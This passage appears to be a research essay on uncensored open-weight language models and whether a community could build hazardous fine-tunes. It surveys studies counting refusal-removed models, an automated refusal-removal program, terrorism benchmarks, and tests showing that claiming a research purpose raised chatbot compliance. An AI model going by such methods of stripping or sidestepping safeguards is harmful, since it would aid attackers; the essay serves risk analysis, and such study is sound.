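One could object that a public community is unnecessary if a few skilled people can supply everyone else. Apache's eight users and the windsurfers von Hippel describes in *Introduction and Overview* (2005) are good precedents. One windsurfer put foot straps on his board so he could jump without losing it. Within a day or two, several of the roughly ten people who regularly sailed together had made their own. The sport eventually had more than a million participants, and a large share of the boards sold used the group's ideas.

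NightScout, a system for monitoring a diabetic child's blood sugar remotely, is a more recent case. John Costik, a software engineer whose son had diabetes, found a way to send readings from a commercial monitor to the internet, and posted a picture of it on Twitter in 2013. Other engineers with diabetic children joined him. The users' Facebook group soon had more than 6,800 members, while the developers kept fixing faults and adding features.

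In all three cases, the makers used their own product and kept benefiting from improving it. Early versions were useful, and other people could see what worked and copy it. The makers of uncensored models share most of these advantages. They can use their models every day, and one person can serve a large audience, so a small group could plausibly keep supplying them for years.

The makers of a hazardous fine-tune would get much less out of it during development. Few of them would have a regular use for it, and an early version might be no better than the original model. If testing it properly requires a laboratory procedure, most members couldn't tell whether a new version was better. The group would then depend on someone willing to do a lot of work before seeing any benefit.

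A hazardous community would also be vulnerable to people leaving. *Myth* (2024) cites a study of 18 open-source software projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped completely for a year or more. The paper's full title calls the danger of losing core developers a myth, and a public project can often recruit replacements. But *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) found that popular projects may fail to attract new contributors after the main ones leave. Some developers in that study thought the risk was smaller for projects with a company behind them. A secretive hazardous group would have no company behind it and couldn't recruit openly.

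A small group can also run out of time for difficult work if it has to do the routine work itself. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, total contributions fell by as much as 20–30% when the most interested people contributed first, because they spent their time on basic tasks that others would have done. A few experts who had to find hosts, write instructions and answer beginners' questions might never get to the difficult work.

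These problems matter most when the supply needs constant renewal. An uncensored model loses its appeal once a better base model comes out, but somebody else can apply the same method to the new one if the makers have published it. Cyberattack tools need updating as defenders fix flaws. Biological knowledge goes out of date more slowly, so a capable biology fine-tune could stay dangerous long after its makers lost interest, if they finished it and somebody kept a copy.

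## Uncensored language models: the nearest existing case

People have been sharing uncensored language models since at least 2023, and a few prolific accounts supply a large audience. The people who make these models are the closest thing so far to a community around hazardous models, because they deliberately undo developers' safety training. Most of them seem to do it for reasons unrelated to attacks.

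### An early defence

In 2023 Eric Hartford, a developer who had released several uncensored models, defended them in a blog post called *Uncensored Models*. Many open chatbots at the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers, so they learned its refusals too. Hartford thought they had also absorbed a liberal American outlook, and he wanted every country, party and religion to be able to have its own model.

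He also argued that refusals got in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, erotic role-play, or satisfying curiosity about how bombs work. In his view, anyone who wanted to give a model their own values needed to start with one that didn't already have someone else's. He also felt that software on his own computer should do what he wanted, just as his toaster did.

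Hartford agreed that public chatbots should refuse dangerous requests. He told his readers that they were responsible for what they did with an uncensored model, as they would be with a knife or a car.

The argument for models with different values is compatible with a model refusing to help with a bomb. The ownership argument would cover anything a model was able to do, but it only supports removing refusals, not adding dangerous abilities.

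Readers' comments ranged from thanks to mockery. One offered powerful hardware and asked for help making an uncensored model for programming. Another wondered how Hartford could remove biased answers without introducing a bias of his own. A third said he obviously just wanted erotic role-play. Hartford later asked GPT-4 for a reply, expecting a more civil one than his human critics had written, and published it as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He saw some merit in both sides but still thought his own argument was stronger.

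### How the supply grew

The number of uncensored models on Hugging Face rose quickly after that. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 42 new ones in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including repackaged copies. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, says the site listed more than 6,000 models made with one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

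The most detailed survey, by 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The team searched Hugging Face for telltale words in several languages, went through everything posted by 15 prolific makers, and had an AI model sort the 17,727 results. This left 12,360: 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

At least 1,055 accounts had made originals. Of these, 61% published a single model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the total. The repackagers, who numbered at least 1,011, were largely different people, and only 24% of the makers also repackaged models.

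Repackaging was much more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the copies. One of the three takes public requests and has had about 3,000 discussions with users. Another belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, of which only 364 were uncensored. 10a Labs saw no sign that repackagers and makers were explicitly coordinating. After a maker posts a model, strangers may prepare versions of it for home computers.

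This arrangement spares skilled makers much of the routine work that can use up a small group's time. Makers of hazardous fine-tunes might get the same help, at least from repackagers who convert files in bulk without checking them closely.

Repackaging also makes the models hard to withdraw. Hugging Face no longer has the profile or models of one of the three big repackagers, but 10a Labs reports that copies survive elsewhere. Originals had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each, but a few makers raise that average considerably. One maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies in total, and without that maker the average would be about 1.9.

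### What changed in late 2025

Removing refusals used to take some knowledge of how language models work internally. In late 2025 a free program automated the process, and new originals rose from an average of about 89 a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

People who used the program were also more likely to make more than one model. About 49% made only one, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning. One maker produced models from 72 families of base models in 79 days.

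Automation probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The program accounted for about 54% of new originals in early 2026, or roughly 180 a month. About 155 a month were made in other ways, still well above the earlier average, perhaps partly because that average includes the beginning of 2024, when far fewer people were doing this.

Most of this activity involves small models. About 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' data have between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a gaming graphics card. The largest open-weight models have a trillion or more. Small models that never refuse are less worrying than the totals suggest, although small models are improving.

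Makers also build on whatever base models are available. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored releases in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of Qwen. 10a Labs attributes the increase to Qwen's wide use, since several of the most prolific makers still worked mostly with Western models. The shift matches the nomadic pattern that Choksi and colleagues saw across Hugging Face.

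### What people built with them

10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, security tools 16% and document-processing programs 16%. 10a Labs classed 411 of the projects (25%) as explicitly malicious.

That 25% is uncertain for several reasons. An AI model made the classifications in a single pass, and nobody compared them with human judgements, so the error rate is unknown. The definition covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that exploits the absence of safeguards, which could include a lot of pornography and provocation. The other 1,232 projects all went into a category called "ambiguous", which could include both a private diary assistant and a tool for breaking into networks. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators.

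Lin and colleagues got a very different result from a smaller set of 229 GitHub projects that used uncensored models. Two security professionals read through the projects and judged that most had benign purposes. They classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all for "not safe for work" role-play or stories, including one that imitated Hitler. The two teams searched at different times and in different ways, so some of the gap may be real. But if the concern is crime, 25% is probably too high.

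Few of the 1,643 projects seem to have attracted much interest. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of "likes", or an average of about seven each. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise started before the automated program came out, and 10a Labs links it to a service that made models easier to install. Ease of use evidently mattered more to these developers than having thousands more models to choose from.

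Companies also take part, so some of what looks like hobbyist work began as paid work. One commercial service commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist maker, and volunteers then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

### Why the counts differ

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models, more than three times as many as the originals 10a Labs counted. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608. Most of the difference comes from what each study included.

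| Study | Models published up to | Main count | Repackaged copies | How it identified them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals | 8,164, counted separately | Keywords, known makers and an AI classifier |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 pages | Included in the total | Keywords, including "roleplay" |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 models | 8,647 of the total | Links to known uncensored models and datasets |

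Repackaged copies are the largest source of difference between the two counts. Without them, Lin and colleagues' total falls to 2,951, compared with 4,018 originals and merges for 10a Labs. The higher figure is plausible after eight more months of fast growth, even though 10a Labs' search began only in 2024.

Lin and colleagues also counted base models that had never learned to refuse, including one with about 20 million downloads. Nobody had uncensored these models, so they don't belong in a measure of the community's work. But the researchers also traced how models were related, so they could find altered models whose pages didn't mention the alteration. Sokhansanj's keyword search would miss those. It could also wrongly include some models, since one described as good for role-play may still refuse many requests.

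All three studies count pages on a hub, so a model that someone posts twice is counted twice. They also leave out private sharing and most other sites. 10a Labs notes that GitHub returns no more than 1,000 results per search, so its study will have missed some projects, particularly those in Chinese and Japanese.

Sokhansanj found that the 8,608 pages had 43.1 million recorded downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular version of Qwen. The pages made up about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face at the time. Twenty accounts received nearly 86% of the downloads.

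### Whether the models do what their makers promise

Sokhansanj gave 20 altered models and five ordinary ones 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and dangerous instructions. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. 10a Labs cites an earlier version of the paper, which gave 74.1% for the altered models. GPT-5 scored the answers, and in a sample of 300, its judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time.

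Lin and colleagues got similar results with 55 harmful requests. The 84 uncensored models they tested answered 69% without refusing, while the 22 ordinary models answered 23%. The labels are evidently accurate on average, although many uncensored models still refuse some requests.

Neither test shows whether the answers were useful. Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance, so a confident but useless recipe would have passed. He also found that larger altered models were no more compliant than smaller ones. That is plausible for compliance, but there is no reason to expect a small model to be as capable as a large one in biology or hacking.

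### What makers and users want

The makers' own descriptions are the broadest evidence of what the models are for. Lin and colleagues sorted the tags and text on each model's page into ten kinds of use, and a model could have several. Nearly 44% of the models promised uncensored output in general. About 30% offered "not safe for work" role-play, which included erotic, dark and self-harm themes, and 20% offered "not safe for work" stories. Programming came to 7%, offensive security to 3.6%, and medical advice and anatomy to 3.4%. (Popular models count for more here, because each repackaged copy has its own page.)

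None of the ten categories covered biological weapons. The researchers based the categories on tags that model makers chose, so few if any makers can have openly advertised this use. Anyone who did make a model for that purpose would have good reason to label it as something else.

Usage data also suggests that fiction is the main attraction of open models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of hosted models. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the text that open models processed, and programming for 15–20%. Programming requests tend to be much longer, so role-play's lead would probably be even larger if measured by number of requests.

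But most OpenRouter users were not using uncensored models. Sokhansanj checked the service in October 2025 and found only one uncensored model among 529. Many people who want role-play can apparently get it from an ordinary open model, and only some need one that doesn't refuse requests. The data leaves out everyone who runs models at home, including the people who care most about privacy.

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied that group by collecting more than 730,000 comments from a large Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own computers and reading 2,270 of them closely. Members liked having a model that no company could change without warning. One used a model in therapy work and needed to keep patients' information private, while another objected to sending data to an American company that was getting rich from it. Cost mattered too,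 and one member calculated that a large job had cost $20 in electricity at home, against $400 from the cheapest online provider.

Uncensored models were popular on the forum for horror stories and erotic role-play, which some members defended as safer than conventional pornography. Members also objected on principle to a company deciding what they could read, and one compared a model with safety limits to a dull knife. Hartford gave much the same reasons in 2023. The researchers chose heavily discussed threads, and only one person coded them, so the study is more reliable on the range of motives than on how common each one is.

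The forum also shows people testing and improving one another's work, which uploads alone can't show. Lee and colleagues describe a member who released a fine-tune but couldn't afford to train larger versions. Others donated computing power, trained them and shared repackaged copies. Commenters regularly challenged flattering test results and reported where a model failed, and makers often responded with new tests or improved versions. Much of this concerned open models in general, but makers of uncensored models can use the same tools and advice.

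Security work is a smaller motive, and it is harder to interpret because testers and criminals may want the same model. Both companies and hobbyists publish models for this work. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face removed one whose maker had marketed it for cyberattacks.

Makers sometimes add abilities as well as removing refusals, most obviously in fiction. Lin and colleagues identified 398 datasets containing harmful material. People had copied 28 of these from sources such as Reddit, role-play forums and chatbot services. Role-play fans are willing to collect data because they enjoy the result and can tell at once whether a scene works.

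### The argument over unrestricted models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann created the program that automated refusal removal. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report syndicated in The Irish Times, includes his claim that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads. 10a Labs' figures imply only about 800 original models by early March. Weidmann's number is from May and may include copies, which would explain much of the difference. The reporters used his program to alter one of Meta's models in under ten minutes without specialist hardware.

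Weidmann told NPR that AI is a way to process and retrieve information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. He also objects to a very small number of companies deciding what is acceptable, which he says creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He believes that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

The comparison with a search engine is hard to reconcile with the argument about power. Controlling models that only retrieve information people could find anyway would make a company an annoyance, but would hardly let it rule indefinitely. If models are powerful enough for exclusive access to matter that much, then a dangerous person with an unrestricted model matters too. Someone could still hold both views by arguing that concentrated power is the greater danger, but they would have to judge how much harm an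 individual could do.

His critics accept that unrestricted models have good uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, says police could use them to simulate attacks. They object to how easily anyone can get one. Schwartz says that work that once took a senior data scientist now takes a $400 laptop. Alice and the Financial Times found that altered models responded to requests about biological weapons and malware, though the newspaper doesn't say how accurate or useful the answers were.

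Hunter is more troubled by the models' tone than by the information they give. He describes altered models cheerfully praising a plan to build a bomb, and worries about the effect on someone with no other social connections. This is a good reply to the comparison with a search engine, because search engines don't praise a user's plans. NPR's evidence that dangerous people use these models is anecdotal, and includes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack.

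The essay *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* partly defends Weidmann's side. It argues that safety training mainly prevents accidents, though people have come to see it as protection against every kind of harm. Removing refusals changes little for a determined attacker if they can get around them anyway. It could change much more for Hunter's isolated user, who has no fixed plan and might have stopped if the model had refused or pushed back.

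Members of the Reddit forum were mostly unworried. Lee and colleagues found that they supported unrestricted fine-tuning and thought bad actors would exist whatever models were available. Some expected a ban would only move models to less trustworthy sources, where files might carry malware. People with these views probably wouldn't do much to stop a hazardous fine-tune from circulating, but that is very different from wanting to build one. They mostly asked for a private, cheap model that would write the story they had in mind.

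## Whether dangerous users need a community of their own

Someone planning an attack could download the same uncensored model as someone writing a horror story, and neither would have to know the other existed. If attackers can cause serious harm with models that hobbyists made for other purposes, it matters much less whether a community ever forms around hazardous capabilities.

### How the argument works

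The free-ride argument needs three things to be true:

- People who remove a model's refusals for harmless reasons also remove them for dangerous subjects.
- The underlying model has abilities that would help someone cause mass harm.
- A few dangerous people find the altered model and use it.

If so, nobody has to make a hazardous fine-tune, and the dangerous users never have to meet.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models bioterrorism in stages. It starts with the number of people who have the resources and intent, then estimates their chances of technical and operational success, the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. A much cruder version shows why a community may be unnecessary. Suppose n people a year attempt an attack, a share u of them use an altered AI model, and the model raises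 each user's chance of success from s₀ to s₁. The expected number of extra successful attacks per year is n × u × (s₁ − s₀).

With invented figures of 100 people, half of whom use the model, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, the formula gives 0.2, or one extra attack every five years. The formula has no term for the size of a hazardous community, so the total can be above zero even if no such community exists. A community could still increase the total by producing better models, which would raise s₁, or by writing guides that brought in more users. If the altered model helps no more than a search engine does, the total can be zero despite millions of downloads.

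The number of people who would try is very uncertain. The essay *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* discusses open-weight models capable enough to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons. It estimates that releasing them would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models were that capable. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, to which the essay attributes about 30 million deaths. It puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". Exactly 0.1% would account for only 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take a chance of about 0.3% or some deadlier pandemics. The essay says that its estimate depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. There are few past attacks on which to base that number. Breaking Defense's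 *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article, mentions only a handful of terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction in recent decades.

### Whether refusals disappear on every subject

Makers mostly advertise uncensored models for fiction or unrestricted conversation, so it isn't obvious that the models would also help a terrorist. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that counters terrorist use of the internet, tested this in 2026 in a pilot of a new benchmark. Its team put requests for help with terrorism to 27 leading models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The requests covered 26 kinds of misuse. In different versions of the same request, the user said they wanted to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose or claimed to be a researcher. The models got one chance to answer, and the team didn't push back on refusals.

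Two of the 27 were uncensored models that third parties made and posted on well-known hubs. One complied with 89% of the requests and the second with 100%. If the team divided the requests evenly, each model gave about 90 answers, so the second might still refuse up to about 3% of similar requests. Removing refusals in general evidently removed them for terrorism too.

The team picked these two models as a worst case, though. In the larger samples that Sokhansanj and Lin's team tested, altered models still refused some requests. That is a minor obstacle for a determined user, who can download another model if the first one refuses.

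The gap between uncensored and ordinary models is also narrower than the labels suggest. Across the whole pilot, models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of responses they warned the user but answered. When the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A terrorist who lied about their purpose could therefore often get an answer from a model with its safeguards intact. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that researchers have also removed the safeguards from a closed model, using the fine-tuning service its developer offered to customers.

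Tech Against Terrorism also graded usefulness, because a model can comply and still be wrong. It compared the answers with what a competent person could find on the web in a similar amount of time, and about a third gave real help beyond that. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went further than public information. The graders judged that nine of them had given accurate, usable instructions.

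Those counts include any model that gave even one such answer, so they are little help in estimating how often models give them. They also put explosives in the same category as biological weapons, and the organisation's main example of accurate instructions concerns explosives, so they are weak evidence about pandemics. But only two models in the sample were uncensored, so at least seven of the nine gave their instructions with the developer's safeguards in place. Some dangerous users may therefore not need hobbyists' help.

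### What a willing model can do

An uncensored model can help users only as far as its capabilities allow. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is one of the few public attempts to measure how much help that could be. Wallace and colleagues trained one version for biology and another for cyberattacks. Both fell short of o3, which is itself below OpenAI's "High" level of danger. In biology, gpt-oss was at best slightly more capable than existing open-weight models.

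OpenAI's result is probably closer to an upper limit than to what a free rider could have found on a hub, because hobbyists who uncensor a model seldom add biology training. The comparison with other open-weight models is less reassuring. Releasing gpt-oss added little danger partly because anyone could already download a model of roughly the same ability.

Open-weight models have improved much since then. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Shortly before, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had used a 32-step cyberattack exercise to test the version running on Moonshot's servers. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Getting through half of a long attack is still a considerable ability for a model that anyone can download.

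Few people could run Kimi K3, however, because its 2.8 trillion parameters are far too many for a home computer. Hobbyists mostly uncensor models small enough for a laptop or a gaming PC. An attacker working alone would have to choose between a small model that is easy to run and a large one that can do more. Tech Against Terrorism warns that a provider in a permissive country could remove this trade-off by hosting an uncensored version of a large model for anyone with an account. One company with enough hardware could do this without a community.

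Removing refusals can also damage a model. OpenAI's team avoided this, but results elsewhere vary, particularly with the largest models, and some altered models perform measurably worse or change in ways unrelated to refusal. Someone using an altered model for fiction would probably notice the damage, but someone using it for chemistry they don't understand might not.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing text about dangerous biology and then training language models of about seven billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The study then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered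 models withstood more than ten times as much of this text as models whose safeguards had been added after training.

If every capable open-weight model were like this, an uncensored one would answer a bioterrorist's questions but provide little help. Someone would have to add the missing ability deliberately, so a dedicated community would matter again.

There are several reasons not to count on filtering. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for instance by a search tool. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, yet the worst-case version, which could search the web, outscored human experts on the written test. Filtering probably also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can leave out texts on dangerous viruses, but can hardly train a good programming model without teaching it much of what a hacker needs.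 Attackers can also choose their model, so one strong release trained on unfiltered data would undo much of the benefit. In May 2026, WYSU still described the research on filtering as early.

### What attackers have used so far

Most of the documented cases involve ordinary chatbots. According to Breaking Defense, police called the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The article also mentions a school shooter in Canada who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an Indian charge sheet over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. Investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect learned about making explosive devices from YouTube and ChatGPT.

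Tech Against Terrorism keeps a wider count, which by July 2026 included more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. These involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The attackers might have killed as many people without AI, so the death toll does not measure uplift.

Armed groups use AI as well. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told her they had begun using it years ago. According to Ingram, in *The handler was the app*, her study drew on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. Ingram retells how a commander asked a chatbot how his fighters' motorcycles could clear the trenches around army bases. A model has no reason to refuse a question about jumping a motorcycle unless the user explains what it is for, so removing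 refusals adds nothing to this kind of help.

American government auditors have shown that ordinary chatbots will sometimes go much further. *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Government Accountability Office released in November 2026, describes covert tests in which investigators used common platforms to create viable attack plans. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) identifies the four chatbots as Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Juelich says that all four produced such plans, including for mass-casualty bombings and attacks on the electrical grid. The investigators themselves judged the plans viable, and nobody tried them out.

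The evidence on uncensored models is much thinner. The pro-ISIS user whom WYSU mentioned is a doubtful example. Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*, which first reported the case in January 2026, says the user was describing a hosted service with a paid tier, not a model downloaded from a hub. The user claimed that the paid version would give instructions for making any explosive. The organisation's researchers could not get step-by-step instructions from the free version. They did not test the paid one, so the claim could still be true.

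WYSU has a clearer example of free riding, though it involves ordinary crime. A user on a cybercrime forum wanted to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another member recommended the program that hobbyists use to remove refusals automatically. Nobody on the forum had to write the program or know the person who did. It is unknown whether the would-be scammer used it.

Other reports are less specific. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) cites government-backed researchers who found that extremists were increasingly turning to uncensored models, but gives no numbers. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes an Islamic State supporter who used an open-source AI tool to spread translated propaganda. The supporter benefited from a general-purpose tool without having to build one, but spreading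 propaganda is far from causing mass harm.

The cases probably undercount the use of uncensored models. A company that runs a chatbot can keep records of what a user asked and give them to the police, while a model on someone's own computer leaves no record with any company. Prosecutions also lag behind events by months or years, and uncensored models became much easier to make only in late 2025. Even so, after a year of fast growth in the supply of these models, there is not yet a well-documented attack that depended on one.

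### Whether terrorists would want such a model

Many terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change much. CSIS describes terrorist groups as cautious organisations that prefer methods they know will work. Guns and bombs accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade. A failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose a group's members, and repeated testing gives the authorities more chances to notice. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers somewhat more competent, but not to stop them panicking or organising badly. Most groups have also shown limited interest in killing large numbers of people with biological weapons.

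In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) make a similar case. They accept that AI could help terrorists research targets and methods, but expect it to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do. Terrorists have historically favoured tools that are cheap, accessible, simple and easy to adapt.

Tech Against Terrorism agrees with nearly all of that but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that an uncensored model on a private computer is close to an ideal terrorist technology by the sceptics' own criteria, because it is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. It also needs no account, nobody logs the conversations, and no company can cut off access.

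This argument is convincing about secrecy, which some extremists clearly care about. In 2023, according to GNET, a media outlet that supports the Islamic State published a guide to using AI tools while protecting one's privacy. The argument is less convincing about simplicity. A chatbot already on someone's phone is simpler to use than a model they have to install, and it is usually more capable. The GAO tests suggest that it will also sometimes help.

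That could change if companies get better at stopping misuse. Breaking Defense recommends that they strengthen safeguards around conventional weapons and work with the police to find suspicious accounts. If they succeed, private uncensored models will look better by comparison. Gomes similarly thinks that restricting open-weight models would push some users towards unsupervised places unless they had a monitored alternative.

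The sceptics also describe typical terrorists, whereas the free-ride argument depends on only a few unusual ones. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, went beyond guns and bombs when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. People acting alone may be more open to AI than organisations, because they have nobody else to ask. Broekaret and Clarke, two analysts who think the alarm about AI and the Islamic State is overdone, still say tools that make planning easier are especially useful to decentralised movements and the attackers they inspire.

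If the sceptics are right, dangerous users are less likely to form a community of their own and more likely to use what others have built. CSIS expects terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms instead of developing advanced systems themselves. People who behave like that won't spend months improving one another's fine-tunes, but they will use whatever is already available.

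What dangerous users could do with a model depends on the kind of attack. Breaking Defense argues that AI is most likely to make conventional attacks deadlier. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, while the 2013 Boston Marathon attack and its aftermath killed five. The article attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which a model could help with. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* likewise expects freely available open models to drive many of the risks short of an existential threat, though they are less powerful than the leading closed ones.

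For attacks like these, it is already plausible that attackers could rely on other communities' work. A pandemic is harder to judge, because the attacker would also have to succeed in a laboratory, and in Hong and colleagues' trial, mid-2025 models with their filters off did not help more novices finish the core tasks. Cyberattacks are probably in between, because they need no laboratory, but the models best at them are too large for most individuals to run.

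### Predictions about the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and Juelich, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Its attention to distributors is relevant to modified open models because users usually get these from a hub or hosting company rather than the original developer.

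If the free-ride argument is right, investigators would find after such an attack that the attacker had used a general uncensored model, made by someone with no connection to the plot and no interest in weapons. If the attacker had used an ordinary chatbot instead, the supply of uncensored models would have made no difference in that case. A model that several people had deliberately trained for the task would be the strongest evidence that a hazardous community, public or hidden, had mattered.

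## Checking results and the speed of improvement

People training a model together for an attack would need to tell whether each version was better than the last. Civitai's users could do this by looking at the images a model produced, but someone testing a model's advice on laboratory work would have to follow it in a laboratory and wait for the results.

### The iteration cycle

An iteration cycle is one round of making a derivative, testing it and learning what to change. In a community, one person can make a version, others can compare it with earlier ones and report what went wrong, and the maker or a stranger can revise it. For example, the Civitai user who complained that an ordinary phrase spoiled the picture had tested a version and reported a problem.

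If testers can't tell a better version of a model from a worse one, a maker who follows their feedback will change the model at random or in whatever direction pleases them. A community can therefore improve a model only in ways its members can judge, no matter how many members it has.

Images are about the easiest results to check, because a glance is usually enough. Code is nearly as easy, since anyone can run a program to see whether it works, and a computer can do the checking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how one company, Z.AI, automated checking to train GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026. Z.AI used AI agents to build practice tasks and a separate agent to grade the model's attempts. It trusted a grader only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected untouched or unfinished work.

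Text is harder to check. Role-play fans can judge a scene by whether they enjoy it, but someone reading instructions on an unfamiliar subject can judge only whether the instructions sound plausible, and language models write plausible prose even when it is false. A group that used such ratings to improve a model might make its answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

Hobbyists can judge an image model by looking at its images, but biological advice has to be tested in a laboratory, which is slow and often gives results that are hard to interpret. If a dish of cells dies, the model may have given bad advice, or the novice may just as easily have contaminated the dish.

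### Ninety days of testing

Suppose that one person works for 90 days without a break, running one test at a time, and that one change in 50 is a real improvement.

| Time per cycle | Example of a check | Cycles in 90 days | Expected improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | Looking at an image | 129,600 | 2,592 |
| One hour | Running code through a long set of tests | 2,160 | 43 |
| Four weeks | A laboratory experiment | 3 | 0.06 |

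The one-in-50 rate is invented, and the real rate would vary by field. Nobody works nonstop, either. A hobbyist with an hour a day would get through 5,400 one-minute cycles or 90 one-hour cycles. The experimenter might still manage three cycles, because cells grow unattended, but three attempts give only about a 6% chance of finding at least one improvement.

A hundred people testing different changes at once could run 300 experiments in the 90 days, and each round would have an 87% chance of producing at least one improvement. But they would still have only three rounds, so nobody could build on more than two rounds of earlier results.

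Hobbyists would also have to recognise an improvement. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, so few people finished the core tasks that even with 153 participants, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The difference between two fine-tunes of the same model would probably be smaller than the difference between having a model and having none, so hobbyists would need an even larger trial to rank them.

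Computer predictions also help people discard bad ideas before testing them in a laboratory. If a program raised the share of good candidates from one in 50 to one in five, the chance of finding an improvement in three experiments would rise from 6% to 49%. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could carry out the first steps of working with biological software, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents let expert users test and revise far more designs than before.

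A prediction can be wrong, though, and someone who keeps the best-scoring design out of thousands will tend to pick one whose predicted score is too high. These tools, which include biological foundation models, also mostly predict how a molecule or a cell will behave, so they are little help in finding out whether a beginner can follow a page of instructions.

Automated laboratories could shorten the experiments. GovAI describes early projects in which an AI chooses the experiments and people do the physical work, and says it may become possible to automate the physical work too. A robot can run many samples overnight and handle them identically, which makes comparisons cleaner, but it can't make cells divide faster. If automation cut a cycle from four weeks to one, the lone experimenter would get 12 cycles and about a 22% chance of an improvement.

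Professional scientists also face this delay. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory.

### Scores that measure the wrong thing

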